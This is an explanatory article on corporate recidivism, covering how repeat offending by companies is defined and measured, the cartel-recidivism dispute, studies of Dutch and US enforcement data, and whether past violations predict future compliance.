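# Corporate recidivism: does a company's past misconduct predict its future compliance?

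## What counts as repeat offending by a company?

Corporate recidivism occurs when a company that has broken the law breaks it again. Criminologists use the word recidivism mostly for people who leave prison and return to crime. Regulators, investors and critics often treat a company's past misconduct as a warning about its future. The economist John Connor noted in *Recidivism Revealed* (2010) that the law in many countries also treats repeat offences as a sign that the offender is prone to commit more. Judging how well past offences predict future ones requires evidence from many industries, and that evidence depends heavily on what researchers count as a repeat offence.

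A violation is a breach of a law, rule or order, recorded by an agency or court in a criminal, civil or regulatory case. A company's record is the violations that outsiders know about, which can be far fewer than the breaches it committed. Judging whether a record is bad also requires the base rate, which is the share of comparable companies that offend in a given period, whatever their history. If one in five chemical companies broke a pollution rule each year, a single breach in five years would be ordinary for a chemical company.

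### Where records come from

No single office keeps a complete record of a company's offenses. In the United States, the Justice Department prosecutes corporate crime, and its Antitrust Division handles price-fixing. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices financial markets, the Environmental Protection Agency enforces pollution rules, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration handles workplace hazards. State authorities and private plaintiffs also bring cases. In the European Union, the European Commission fines cartels that cross borders, while national authorities deal with those inside one country. Some authorities withhold offenders' names. Connor reported that Dutch authorities uncovered bid-rigging by some 2,000 construction firms but left most of them unnamed on their website.

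Many cases end in a settlement, and the type of settlement affects what the record shows. A consent order, or consent decree, is a binding agreement in which a company accepts certain duties, usually without admitting wrongdoing, and faces penalties if it breaks them. *Serial Collusion in Context* (Levenstein, Marvão and Suslow, 2015) describes one from 1980 that barred Rea Construction for ten years from fixing prices or rigging bids on paving work and provided for inspections. Such decrees let the Justice Department demand documents and ask a court to hold an offender in contempt, which is easier than proving a new conspiracy.

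Prosecutors can also use a deferred prosecution agreement, in which they file criminal charges and later drop them if the company meets set terms, or a non-prosecution agreement, in which they file no charges as long as the company keeps its side. Any of these settlements may come with a monitor, an outsider who checks the company's compliance for a fixed period and reports on it. A deal can count for less on a company's record than a conviction. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Kaleb Byars on the Double Standard in the Sentencing Guidelines*, the US federal guidelines count a deferred prosecution agreement towards an individual's criminal history but not towards a company's.

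### The dispute over price-fixing cartels

A cartel is a group of competitors who secretly agree to fix prices, rig bids or share out customers. Research on cartels shows how much the measured rate of repeat offending can depend on the definition. Connor collected data on more than 600 international cartels that came to light between 1990 and 2009. He counted a company as a repeat offender if it had a second conviction for cartel conduct, "no matter where or when the earlier violation took place". He found 389 such companies, or 18.4% of the cartel members he could name, and concluded that penalties were failing to deter. His count included companies that had belonged to several cartels at once and had not been punished before joining the last one. He included them partly because it is often unclear when a particular company joined or left a cartel.

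Three Justice Department officials answered him a year later in *Recidivism Eliminated* (Werden, Hammond and Barnett, 2011). They used the criminologist's definition of recidivism, under which a company reoffends only if it joins a new cartel after being punished for an old one. Their search covered the period from 23 July 1999, when a US court first sentenced a foreign defendant to prison in an international cartel case, to the time of writing in 2011. They found no company that, after a US conviction or a grant of leniency in that period, had joined another cartel that the United States went on to prosecute.

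Much of the gap comes from the order of events. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Serial Offenders* (2015), a paper for the OECD, explains why a company can face repeated prosecutions without having reoffended after the first. Under the "amnesty plus" policy, a company that pleads guilty to a cartel in one product can escape prosecution for a cartel in a second product by reporting it, and it pays a smaller fine for the first. If it doesn't report the second cartel and prosecutors find out, they seek a heavier penalty. A company under investigation therefore has good reason to search its other divisions and confess what it finds. Prosecutors then bring a series of cases, sometimes over years, about cartels that operated at the same time.

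Levenstein and colleagues applied several definitions of repeat offending to 510 companies that the European Commission fined for collusion between 1998 and 2014. Of these, 89 were fined more than once, 10 started a cartel after an investigation into an earlier one, and 5 started a cartel after a fine for an earlier one. The share of repeat offenders is about 17% on the loosest definition and 1% on the strictest.

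On the strict test, the Dutch chemical company Akzo Nobel is a repeat offender in Europe but not in the United States. A US court sentenced one of its affiliates in July 2001 over a cartel in monochloroacetic acid. Another affiliate stayed in a hydrogen peroxide cartel until December 2001, but it had joined in 1998, before the sentencing, so Werden and colleagues did not count this as a relapse. Levenstein and colleagues report that the European Commission first convicted Akzo in 2001 and that the company helped form a new cartel in calcium carbide in 2004.

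In *Oceanic Disparities in Cartel-Recidivism Attitudes and Penalties* (2016), Connor disputed the figure of zero, reporting about 20 cases that appeared to meet even the strictest legal test for a heavier US fine. Connor also accused the Justice Department of ignoring its own sentencing rules.

The argument continued in January 2026, when the journal *Competition Policy International* published both sides on the same day. Gregory Werden, who favours a strict definition, wrote in *Recidivism, Multiple Offending, and Serial Offending in Antitrust* (PYMNTS, 2026) that the United States appears to have had no antitrust recidivism since the 1999 sentencing. Four other lawyers, whose article Morrison Foerster (2026) summarised, likewise attributed many repeat prosecutions to the incentive to confess overlapping conspiracies. Ratner and Madiraju replied in *99 antitrust problems* that a narrow definition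 leaves out companies that do the same harm to customers. They prefer the term "serial collusion", which covers repeated offences whether or not anyone punished the first. Both sides have a stake in the answer. Werden was defending a programme he had helped to run, and Ratner and Madiraju work for Hausfeld, a firm that sues cartels for damages.

Neither count is enough to forecast whether a company will offend again. Connor's figure shows that collusion often involved several parts of one firm, but not that it continued after the firm was caught. The Justice Department's figure is evidence about whether American punishment deters offenders from repeating one crime. Forecasting requires knowing how much likelier a company with a conviction is to offend than a similar company without one, which can't be estimated from a sample made up only of convicted cartel members.

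### Four traps in reading a record

Most cartels probably never come to light. Connor put the share that authorities discover and punish at 10% to 30%. If they caught one in five, and each detection were independent of the others, then of 100 companies that each joined two cartels, 64 would have clean records, 32 would have one conviction and only 4 would look like repeat offenders. In practice detections are not independent, because amnesty plus makes a second discovery more likely after the first, while a company with practice may hide better. Levenstein and Suslow (2015), in *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, found that US cartels with known dates had lasted a little over six years on average, so a company that relapsed in 2007 could easily have escaped notice until after Werden and colleagues had published their count of zero repeat offenders.

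Size distorts the record in the other direction, because a company with more sites, product lines and inspections has more exposure, meaning more chances to offend and be caught. If every plant in an industry breaks a rule once in twenty years, a company with one plant will have one violation and a company with a hundred plants will have a hundred, though no plant is more careless than another. A raw count of violations is therefore of little use until someone divides it by exposure. Connor cites work by Dalton and Kesner on antitrust violations between 1980 and 1984, in which 24% of the 250 largest American industrial companies were repeat offenders, against 7.6% of the next 250. He also cites an older study by Clinard and Yeager, which found that large corporations in general committed no more violations per unit of size than smaller ones.

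Penalties can also come long after the conduct. US courts convicted affiliates of the German company Degussa in 2002 and 2004, but Werden and colleagues checked the charges and found that Degussa's part in both cartels had ended in 1998. Hoechst, another German chemical company, was convicted in 1999 and 2003 for conduct that was over by 1997. Anyone who dates offences by their penalties will count relapses that never happened, and may also blame a company's present managers for what their predecessors did.

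The last problem is selection bias, which arises when researchers study cases because they ended badly. Levenstein and Suslow warn that their cartels are not a random sample, since prosecutors chose them and changed their priorities over the years. Connor looked at the 52 companies with the most cartels from 1990 to 2009 and found that none of those punished for cartels in the 1990s had stayed out of cartels after 1999. That result was almost guaranteed, because a company needed at least seven cartels across both decades to make the list, and one that reformed in 2000 would have had to reach seven before then. Accounts of industrial disasters carry the same risk. An investigator who works backwards from an explosion will usually find earlier warnings, but nobody investigates the companies that had similar warnings and no explosion.

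### Who is "the company"?

All of this assumes that the same company committed both the old violation and the new one. Connor assigned every offence to the ultimate parent, including those a subsidiary committed before the parent bought it. Hoechst and Rhône-Poulenc, each with price-fixing convictions, merged in 1999 to form Aventis, which later became part of Sanofi-Aventis. The merged group is second on Connor's list, with 22 cartels. Werden and colleagues objected that a company built from several mergers could reach a double-digit count even if none of its predecessors had ever reoffended. Connor partly agreed, conceding that a company with one offence can become a repeat offender simply by buying another business that has offended before.

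A count that ignores ownership, by contrast, can miss repeat offenders. Levenstein and colleagues did not trace changes of company name in their US data, so they regard their number of repeat offenders as a minimum. According to Ratner and Madiraju, the European Commission attributes a unit's offence to its parent or to the merged group, but the United States does not.

Counting repeat offences also raises the question of what could make misconduct persist in a company. The British lawyer Jeremy Lever, whom Connor quotes, held that "corporations as such do not have propensities" and that heavier penalties should fall on the executives who reoffend. The vitamins cartel of the 1990s gives his view some support. Managers at the Swiss company Hoffmann-La Roche organised it, and the same people later approached the American firm Archer Daniels Midland to set up a cartel in citric acid. Archer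 Daniels Midland's managers then started another in lysine, an animal feed additive. In this case, particular people spread the practice from one company to another. If that is typical, a company's record should predict much less once those people leave, whereas misconduct that stems from the company's incentives and routines should continue without them.

### When agencies bring fewer cases

A company's record also depends on how hard the authorities look for misconduct, and in the United States that effort changed sharply in 2025 and 2026.

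| SEC enforcement actions | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 583 | 456 | 348 |
| Against public companies and their subsidiaries | 80 | 56 | 16 |

The totals come from WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The 2024 figure for public companies comes from NYU Stern, and the later two come from Randall's *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins* (2026). The 16 actions in fiscal 2026 are the fewest since the underlying database began in fiscal 2010, and less than half the previous low of 37. For the first time in the database, none concerned the bribery of foreign officials, after a White House order in February 2025 paused the Justice Department's enforcement of the foreign-bribery law. The timing suggests that the decline reflects a change at the SEC rather than in how companies behaved, since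 93% of the fiscal 2025 actions came before the SEC changed leadership, according to NYU Stern's *SEC Enforcement Actions Against Public Companies and Subsidiaries Drop by 30%*.

The SEC says the fall reflects a choice of better cases. In its statement on fiscal 2025 (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026), it accused earlier leaders of misapplying resources to "pursue media headlines and run up numbers". That may be partly right, in which case some older entries on company records reflect zeal more than serious misconduct. Either way, the absence of an SEC case against a company in 2026 is much weaker evidence of compliance than it was in 2024.

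Other agencies dropped cases already under way. *Canceled Corporate Enforcement* (Claypool, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, found that federal agencies cancelled or froze enforcement against 166 corporations in the first year of President Trump's second term. By the group's count, this let at least 18 corporations avoid a combined $3.1 billion in penalties, Bloomberg Law reported in *White-Collar Enforcement Sinks Under Trump, Group Says* (2026). Agencies cancelled enforcement against 12 of the 18, according to the news site Common Dreams, and the other six settled for much smaller penalties than the Biden administration had sought. The cancelled cases rested on allegations, and some might have failed in court, but no one will be able to tell which from the companies' records.

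Some enforcement has moved from federal agencies to other authorities. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells compliance software, keeps an index of violations in finance, consumer protection and competition. Federal actions over financial violations fell from 45 in the second half of 2024 to 5 in the second half of 2025, but the number of financial violations in the index rose from 35 to 51 over a similar period. Federal agencies accounted for one of the 69 consumer-protection violations logged in the second half of 2025. States and private litigants brought the actions over the other 68, which someone checking only federal files would have missed.

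## How common is repeat offending, and how concentrated is it?

The criminologist Edwin Sutherland made the first large count of corporate offences. He traced court and government commission decisions against the 70 largest non-financial US companies, over about 45 years on average. The offences included anti-competitive conduct, labour law violations, fraud and breaches of wartime regulations. He found 980 decisions, an average of 14 per company, according to Sally Simpson's *Reimagining Sutherland 80 years after white-collar crime* (2019). All but two of the companies had more than one decision against them. Sutherland's book *White Collar Crime* (1949) omitted the companies' names and the case citations that would have revealed them, so readers could not check individual cases.

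The finding that 68 of the 70 companies had at least two adverse decisions does not show that some companies were more careless than others. If all 70 had been equally prone to adverse decisions, and the decisions had arrived at random at an average of 14 per company, a given company would have had about a 1 in 80,000 chance of receiving fewer than two. Almost every company would therefore have counted as a repeat offender.

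Critics objected to what Sutherland had counted. Criminal courts made only 158 of the 980 decisions, and most of the others came from civil courts and administrative commissions. The legal scholar Paul Tappan argued in 1947 that a breach is a crime only if it has been proved by the standards of criminal law. By that definition, the average falls from 14 decisions per company to just over two. The choice of what to count matters even more today. Simpson reports that fewer than 5% of 10,812 federal cases against large US companies from the mid-1990s to the early 2010s were criminal. Among cases over pollution and anti-competitive behaviour, only 42 of 7,988 were criminal, so most large companies will appear to have a clean record if only criminal convictions are checked.

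### Why the counts range from 15% to 97%

In *Patterns of corporate life-course offending*, Simpson, Layana and Galvin (2026) followed 3,385 US companies from the S&P 1500, an index of listed firms, between 1996 and 2013. They counted the criminal, civil and regulatory cases that authorities opened over accounting fraud, bribery, anti-competitive behaviour and pollution. Only 15.4% of the companies had any such cases, far below Sutherland's figure, and those companies had between 1 and 138 each. Nearly 85% of all the companies fell into a group that never or almost never offended, 12.5% offended occasionally, and 2.9%, or about 100 companies, offended often, though less so over time.

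Other counts fall between these two. The table draws mainly on the survey of earlier work in *Longitudinal patterns of regulatory violations in chemical corporations* (Kluin, Blokland and colleagues, 2025), and includes that paper's own result for the Dutch chemical industry.

| Companies | Period | What the researchers counted | Share with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 largest US non-financial firms | About 45 years each | Court and commission decisions under many laws | 97% had more than one |
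| 567 Dutch chemical firms | 2007–2021 | Faults that inspectors recorded | 94% |
| 70 top-ranked Swedish firms | 1999–2008 | Criminal, civil and administrative decisions | Over 85% |
| 4,036 Dutch inland shipping firms | 2015–2020 | Breaches that inspectors recorded | 66% |
| Several thousand US firms | 1994–2011 | Safety, environmental and antitrust violations | 36% |
| 384 large US firms | 1980–1984 | Antitrust convictions | 25% |
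| 3,385 US listed firms | 1996–2013 | Fraud, bribery, competition and pollution cases | 15% |

Differences in detection help explain the gap between the top and bottom rows. Dutch inspectors visit most chemical sites at least once every three years and record each fault they find, whereas a US case enters the data only if an agency opens formal proceedings. The range of laws matters too, since Simpson and colleagues left out labour law and workplace safety. The length of the period explains little of the gap, because at Sutherland's average pace a company would still have collected five or six decisions in the 18 years their study covered.

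*Exploring corporate violations through public data* (Oberheim, Davies and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Burns and colleagues, who looked up 50 of the largest US companies in a modern database of penalties. All 50 reoffended within five years. They averaged 12 violations a year, nearly 40 times the rate Sutherland found in the 1940s. Big companies probably haven't become 40 times worse, since the database draws on about 500 agencies, and many of the environmental and safety laws they enforce didn't exist then.

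### A few companies account for much of the total

Researchers disagree about how many companies offend but agree that some offend far more than others. For *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers*, Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues (2026) searched for studies of corporate offending with at least five years of data and found 33, of which 27 followed the same companies throughout. Most covered large listed companies in the United States. The reviewers could not obtain most of the underlying data, so they compared the findings in words instead of pooling the numbers. They concluded that many companies offend occasionally, others never offend, and a small number offend chronically.

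Seven of the 33 studies found that a small number of companies committed a disproportionate share of the offences. These seven are not fully independent of one another, because four had at least one of the reviewers as an author, and two of those four covered the same Dutch industry. The other three come from Sweden, Australia and the United Kingdom and found the same pattern.

The concentration of offences varies widely. In Dutch inland shipping, 9.6% of companies committed 49% of the violations over five years. In an Australian study of 33 corporate groups between 2010 and 2015, a third of the offending groups committed 76% of the offences, mostly through subsidiaries. Neither figure adjusts for the number of ships or subsidiaries a company had.

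The British study covered 2,952 companies that violated environmental rules from 2000 to 2016. Of these, 528 companies committed 2,442 of the 4,866 violations. The other 2,424 companies, about 82% of the total, had one recorded violation each. Some of them will have offended late in the period, with little time to do so again, and others will have reoffended unnoticed. Even so, the British figure is a useful corrective to Sutherland's, because it suggests that companies outside the very largest often have only one recorded violation.

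The Dutch chemical study offers the best test of concentration, because it records how often inspectors visited as well as what they found. It covers 567 companies subject to the Seveso Directive, a European Union law for sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances. Between 2007 and 2021, safety, labour and environmental inspectors made 5,975 joint inspections and recorded 11,079 violations, an average of almost 20 per company. They checked chemical storage, fire-extinguishing systems, incident reports and emergency plans, among other things.

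Companies with more than 40 violations made up 11% of the sample and accounted for 34% of the violations. Kluin, Blokland and colleagues write that these companies received 19.5% of the inspections, although their chart shows 12%. If 19.5% is correct, inspectors found about 3.2 violations per visit at these companies and 1.5 at the rest. Extra visits therefore explain part of the concentration but not all of it. Bad behaviour may have caused the extra visits, since inspectors who find a serious fault usually return to see whether the company has fixed it.

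These counts ignore how dangerous each violation was. A worker drinking coffee in a room where others handle hazardous substances adds one violation to the company's total, and so does gross neglect that leads to a devastating fire. The companies with the most violations are therefore not necessarily the most likely to have a disaster.

### Rising and falling records

A total of 45 violations doesn't show whether a company committed most of them in its first few years or in its last few. Kluin, Blokland and colleagues used group-based trajectory modelling to distinguish such patterns. The method assumes that companies belong to a small number of hidden groups, each with its own typical curve of violations over time. It estimates the curves that best fit the data and the probability that each company belongs to each group. Researchers try different numbers of groups and choose the version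 that scores best on measures that penalise needless complexity. They then place each company in the group whose curve best matches its history.

The Dutch researchers tried one to nine groups and chose seven. When inspectors had visited a company several times in a year, the researchers averaged the results so that frequent visits would not make the company look worse.

| Pattern from 2007 to 2021 | Companies | Share of all violations | Violations per inspection |
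|---|---|---|---|
| Very low throughout | 105 | 6% | 0.7 |
| Low and falling | 95 | 7% | 0.8 |
| Middling and steady | 138 | 24% | 1.7 |
| Middling and falling | 73 | 15% | 1.9 |
| Low at first, highest by the end | 36 | 10% | 2.8 |
| High and falling | 87 | 25% | 3.2 |
| Very high at first, then falling steeply | 33 | 13% | 5.0 |

More than three quarters of the companies with over 40 violations belonged to groups whose violations were falling. Another 13% belonged to the only group whose violations rose steeply. The 36 companies in that group started with the second-lowest level of violations, about one a year, and ended with the highest, about five and a half a year. Inspectors would have missed this group if they had ranked companies by their early records, and ranking by 15-year totals would have led them to concentrate on many companies that were already improving.

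Some of the improvement may reflect narrower inspections. Across the industry, violations per inspection fell from 2.9 in 2008 to 1.7 in 2021, but inspectors were also checking fewer topics at each visit, and violations per topic fell only from 0.36 to 0.33. The 33 companies that started with the most violations had the steepest decline, from about nine a year to about three, which is more than the change in inspections can explain. Luck probably contributed too, because a company that has had an unusually bad run of inspections tends to do better afterwards even if it changes nothing.

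Violations per inspection fell among the 87 companies in the "high and falling" group, but still averaged 3.2 over the period, compared with 1.9 for the industry. These companies' past records were a fair guide to where they stood relative to others, but overstated how many violations they would later commit.

The groups are a convenient summary, and the method will divide companies into groups even when they vary along a continuous range. About a fifth of the companies had only one or two inspections, too few to show a trend. The researchers could not say why some companies improved and others got worse. The groups did not differ significantly in type of business or in the quantity of dangerous substances on site, and the inspection register had no data on company size or finances. The study therefore can't show whether a bad record still predicts violations after allowing for both size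 and industry.

*Corporate offending in Dutch inland shipping* (Meester, Kluin and colleagues, 2025) found similar movement. It sorted companies into four groups, with violations that were steadily low, steadily high, rising or falling. When the researchers analysed individual ships, the steadily high group disappeared. Persistent offending may therefore have more to do with the business than with any one ship, although a business with many ships also has more chances to record a violation. The researchers describe the uneven distribution of offending as "in constant motion" and advise regulators to keep updating their lists of the worst offenders.

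### The most penalised companies

The most convenient source on individual companies in the United States is Violation Tracker, a database that the research and advocacy group Good Jobs First compiles from government agency records and major private lawsuits. It leaves out penalties below $5,000. By early March 2024 it held more than 600,000 cases since 2000, with penalties totaling over $1 trillion. It lists 127 parent companies that have each paid more than $1 billion.

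Ranking companies by total penalties is a poor way to measure repeat offending, because one large case can outweigh decades of smaller offences. BP is third on the list, with $36.5 billion, mainly because of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. Volkswagen is seventh, with $26.2 billion, nearly all of it for cheating on diesel emissions tests.

Ranking companies by number of cases, by contrast, gives too much weight to small penalties. The big American railroads each have more than 1,000 entries because their safety regulator issues many small penalties. To find companies with repeated serious cases, Good Jobs First counted only penalties of $1 million or more. Bank of America came first with 225, five other banks had more than 100 each, and about two dozen companies of all kinds had at least 50.

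Those totals can still mislead. Bank of America's record includes large cases over the conduct of Merrill Lynch and Countrywide, two firms it took over during the financial crisis. Several authorities can also penalise a company for the same conduct, and the database may list each penalty separately. Oberheim and colleagues note that researchers who used the database to study settlements had to remove such duplicates by hand. Those researchers warned that they might have missed cases that agencies had filed under other company names. The rankings also don't adjust for exposure, so a bank with tens of millions of customers is ranked on the same basis as one with a few thousand.

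### Repeat offenders in criminal settlements

In October 2021 Lisa Monaco, then the US deputy attorney general, said that between 10% and 20% of "significant" corporate criminal resolutions involved companies that had already reached a resolution with the Justice Department. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb quotes her in a memo to clients, *DOJ Announces First Set of Revisions Strengthening Corporate Criminal Enforcement Policies*. A resolution can be a guilty plea or an agreement that avoids one. Monaco repeated the figure in a 2022 speech, *Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Delivers Remarks on Corporate Criminal Enforcement*, this time for "large" resolutions. She gave it as the reason for telling prosecutors to weigh a company's full criminal, civil and regulatory history.

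Monaco did not define "large" or "significant" in the speech, or say how often the new offence resembled the old one or began after the earlier resolution. Her single range of 10% to 20% also can't show whether repeat offending is becoming more common, a question that Lund and Sarin have studied among public companies. If the range is right, a prosecutor who watched only companies with an earlier resolution would miss the other 80% to 90% of these cases.

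The biggest limitation is that the figure, like the cartel counts, covers only companies that got into trouble, so we can't tell from it how much a record raises the risk. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 large companies reach a criminal resolution in a given year, 3 of them for at least the second time. Repeat offenders then make up 15% of the 20, in the middle of Monaco's range. If 50 of the 1,000 companies had an earlier resolution, 6% of those reoffended, compared with 1.8% of the rest who offended, so a record more than tripled the risk. But if 150 had an earlier resolution, the rate was 2% in both groups and a record made no difference.

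Monaco did not say how many large companies had a prior resolution, so her figure is consistent with either case. She did say in her 2022 speech that if a company works in a highly regulated industry, prosecutors should compare its history with those of similar companies to see whether it is an outlier.

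## Does a violation predict more violations of the same kind?

A company that broke a rule last year is usually more likely than its peers to break one this year. Criminologists have long seen the same pattern in people and have two main explanations, and Nagin and Paternoster (2000) reviewed the evidence for both in *Population Heterogeneity and State Dependence*. Population heterogeneity means that some offenders were always riskier than others, so an offence reveals an existing risk. State dependence means that offending changes the offender's later risk. A company's risk might rise because it discovers that a shortcut saves money and goes unpunished, or because it loses the engineers who objected to the shortcut. Its risk can also fall if an inspector's visit frightens the managers or shows them a fault they hadn't known about.

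If companies differ in lasting ways, a company's record stays useful to forecasters for years, but if offending changes a company, the forecast depends much more on what has happened since the offence.

### An example in which no company changes

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, 900 are careful and have a 5% chance of offending in any year, while 100 are careless and have a 40% chance. These chances never change, and inspectors catch every offence. In an average year, 45 careful companies and 40 careless ones offend, a total of 85, so the base rate is 8.5%.

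The following year, about 16 of the 40 careless offenders and 2 of the 45 careful ones will offend again, which is 18 of the 85, or 21%. Among the 915 companies with a clean first year, about 67 will offend, or 7%. Companies that offended in the first year are therefore about three times as likely to offend in the next, although no company has become more or less careful. A first-year offence is still a weak predictor, since more than half of the first year's offenders were careful companies that were unlucky.

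The same numbers illustrate regression to the mean. Companies picked out for an extreme result tend to have a more ordinary one next time, because the bad luck that contributed to the first usually doesn't recur. All 85 offenders broke a rule in the first year and only 18 did so in the second, a fall of 79%. The 915 clean companies went from no offences to 67, so the total stayed at 85. If an agency had sent each of the 85 offenders a stern letter after the first year, it might have credited the letter with the fall. To find out whether the letter worked, the agency would have to compare offenders that received it with similar offenders that did not.

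State dependence can produce the same figures. Suppose instead that all 1,000 companies are identical, and that each has a 7% chance of offending after a clean year and a 21% chance after an offence. About 85 will still offend each year. It takes three years of data to distinguish the two cases.

| Previous two years | Chance of offending now, if companies differ but never change | Chance of offending now, if companies are identical but an offence raises the next year's risk |
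|---|---|---|
| Offence, offence | 36% | 21% |
| Offence, clean | 18% | 7% |
| Clean, offence | 18% | 21% |
| Clean, clean | 6% | 7% |

If each company's risk of offending never changes, only the number of past offences helps predict future ones, and an old offence is as informative as a new one. If companies are otherwise alike but each offence raises the risk of another for a year, only offences from the past year help. Both effects are probably present in real companies. A company's risk also changes as its managers, owners and equipment change, which makes recent offences more informative even when one offence does not make another more likely.

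Years without an offence can also offset an earlier one. In the scenario where companies never change, a company that offended once and then stayed clean for five years has an 8% chance of offending in the next year, slightly below the average for all 1,000. This result holds only because inspectors in the example catch every offence. If they missed most offences, five years with none recorded would be much less reassuring.

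Kluin and colleagues point out in their review that inspectors' return visits can also make misconduct appear persistent. Suppose every company is identical and each visit has a 10% chance of finding a fault. A company visited once a year has a 10% chance of a violation, and one visited three times has a 27% chance. If inspectors visit past violators more often, a record would predict further violations even though the companies were identical and their behavior hadn't changed.

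### Comparing companies with each other and with themselves

Baucus and Near (1991) followed 182 Fortune 500 companies from 1974 to 1983 and studied convictions for antitrust, product liability and other offences. They used event history analysis, which estimates how likely an event is at each point in time, given a company's circumstances up to then. Kluin and colleagues report that adding a company's earlier violations made the model fit the data better. A company's record therefore helped to identify future offenders, but the better fit does not show how much riskier companies with past violations were, or whether they were already riskier before those violations.

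Three other studies in the review also found that earlier violations predicted later ones. One covered 4,621 US firms, and another followed 43 manufacturers from 1928 to 1981. The third used self-reported toxic releases from 23 heavily penalised companies, so the pattern also appears in data that don't depend on which companies inspectors choose to visit.

Two studies of American paper, oil and steel companies make the answer less clear. *Why Do Corporations Obey Environmental Law?* (Simpson, Garner and Gibbs, 2007) examined breaches of permits to discharge waste into water at 67 companies from 1995 to 2000. Permit holders must measure and report their own discharges, so the authorities can compare them with the permitted limits. Simpson and Schell (2009) drew on the same project to study workplace safety violations at 55 companies from 1990 to 2000.

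When Simpson and Schell compared companies with each other, they found that those with more past safety violations had more later ones. But when they followed the same companies over time, violations were associated with fewer offences in later years. Kluin and colleagues report a similar pattern in the water pollution data.

Both results can hold at once. If one steelworks has 10, 8 and 6 violations in three successive years and another has 3, 2 and 1, the first always has more than the second, but both have fewer each year. Past violations can therefore predict which companies will offend more often while overestimating how often they will offend. They led to such overestimates for many of the Dutch chemical companies whose violations fell over 15 years.

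Fewer violations in later years don't prove that the companies learned anything, because comparing a company with itself has a built-in bias. Suppose a careless company from the earlier example, with a constant 40% risk, offends in exactly 4 of 10 years, in random order. For any offending year, 3 of the other 9 years are also offending years, so the chance of an offence the next year is 33%. For any clean year, 4 of the other 9 are offending years, so the chance is 44%. The company seems less likely to offend after an offence, even though its risk never changed. The bias shrinks with more years of data, but over a decade or less it is large enough to matter.

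Simpson, Garner and Gibbs found little evidence that enforcement explained the improvement. The companies with the worst environmental records received more inspections and sanctions, but these had little effect on whether they reoffended.

### Ten years of workplace inspections

The studies so far count violations for whole companies, which can hide whether the same fault came back. In *The re-occurrence of violations in occupational safety and health administration inspections*, Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues tracked individual safety standards at individual factories. They began with 23,499 inspections between 1992 and 2002 in which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, cited a factory for a serious breach of at least one of 91 commonly broken standards. They then checked every planned, complaint-driven and follow-up inspection of the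 same factory over the next ten years to see whether inspectors cited the same standard again.

OSHA's own labels suggest that factories rarely repeat the same kind of violation. Between 1992 and 2012, OSHA cited 942,193 violations at factories in the states it inspects directly. It classed only 1.5% of them as "repeat" violations and about 0.4% as "failure to abate", which means the employer never fixed the original fault.

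These figures are a poor guide to reoffending. For most of the period, OSHA could call a violation a repeat only if it came within three years of the earlier one (five years from 2008 onward). Failure to abate is hard to prove because the inspector must show that the employer never corrected the violation, and two former OSHA officials told the researchers that inspectors may cite a repeat violation instead. The 1.5% is also the share of all violations that were repeats, but forecasting requires the share of cited violations that inspectors find again when they return.

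Mendeloff and colleagues calculated that share for each of the 91 standards. For the typical standard, inspectors cited it again in 4% of later inspections. But many of those inspections could not have found a repeat violation. An inspector who answers a complaint about a blocked fire exit may never see the machine that lacked a guard five years earlier. About 71% of planned inspections covered the whole workplace, compared with 10% of complaint inspections and 6% of follow-ups. OSHA also divides the work between safety inspectors, who check such things as machine guards and railings, and industrial hygienists, who measure dust, noise and chemicals. The rate nearly doubled when the researchers counted only planned inspections by the right kind of specialist.

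| Later inspections counted | Median rate across the 91 standards | Mean rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Planned inspections only | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| All types, by the right specialist | 5.5% | 6.8% |
| Planned inspections by the right specialist | 7.6% | 9.5% |

These are rates per inspection, so a factory inspected several times over ten years has a higher chance of at least one further citation. At 7.6% per inspection, two inspections would give about a 15% chance if the results were independent.

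In planned inspections by the right specialist, the rates exceeded 10% for about a third of the standards and 20% for seven of them. The general rule on guarding machines had the highest rate, at 36%. Inspectors often cite this catch-all rule alongside a narrower one, so the second citation may concern a different machine. The rates were 31% for dust limits and 30% for the duty to control toxic substances through engineering. These rules also cover many hazards, so a factory could break one of them twice over unrelated substances. Still, several narrower machine-guarding rules had rates between 10% and 24%, which the researchers called disturbing.

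Inspectors missed some violations, so the citation rates understate how often factories broke the same rule again. In an earlier study by Mendeloff, a panel of inspectors estimated how often an inspection the day before an accident would have caught the violation that contributed to it. Their estimate was over 80% for machine guards but between 20% and 50% for most other violations. If inspectors catch only a third of the violations of a rule, a citation rate of 7.6% implies that about 23% of the factories were breaking it again.

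Inspectors' habits may raise repeat citation rates for other rules. Inspectors read a factory's file before they visit, so they know what their colleagues found last time. Standards covering more dangerous hazards had higher rates of repeat citation, although the researchers had expected employers to take the most care over these hazards. In most types of inspection, the rate was 9% to 15% higher for each extra point on a seven-point hazard scale. The researchers suspect that inspectors look harder for serious hazards.

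The rates rose a little in the first few years, mainly in health inspections, and then stayed fairly level for the rest of the decade. A citation from eight years ago was about as likely to recur as one from four years ago. This pattern fits lasting differences between factories, or between easy and difficult rules, better than it fits a shock that wears off.

Like the counts of cartels and criminal settlements, the study has no comparison group. Every factory in it had already broken the rule in question, so the rates can't show how much a past citation raises the risk of another violation.

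### Why second inspections find fewer faults

Inspectors usually find far fewer total violations on the second inspection of an American factory than on the first. Mendeloff and colleagues report that Gray and Jones examined OSHA inspections of manufacturers from 1972 to 1983 and found that inspectors cited about half as many violations on the second as on the first. Later inspections brought little further decline. In separate work on health inspections, Gray and Jones found that the first visit had the strongest effect, both on the number of citations and on breaches of limits on workers' exposure to harmful substances. Later researchers repeated the safety study for four periods between 1972 and 2006 and found much the same pattern each time. David Weil studied construction projects by more than 2,000 large firms and found a much smaller drop.

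The obvious explanation is that employers fix what the inspector finds. Many may not have known about the faults, and once cited, they can no longer break the rule out of ignorance. If so, a violation lowers the risk of another, whereas people usually expect a bad record to predict more violations.

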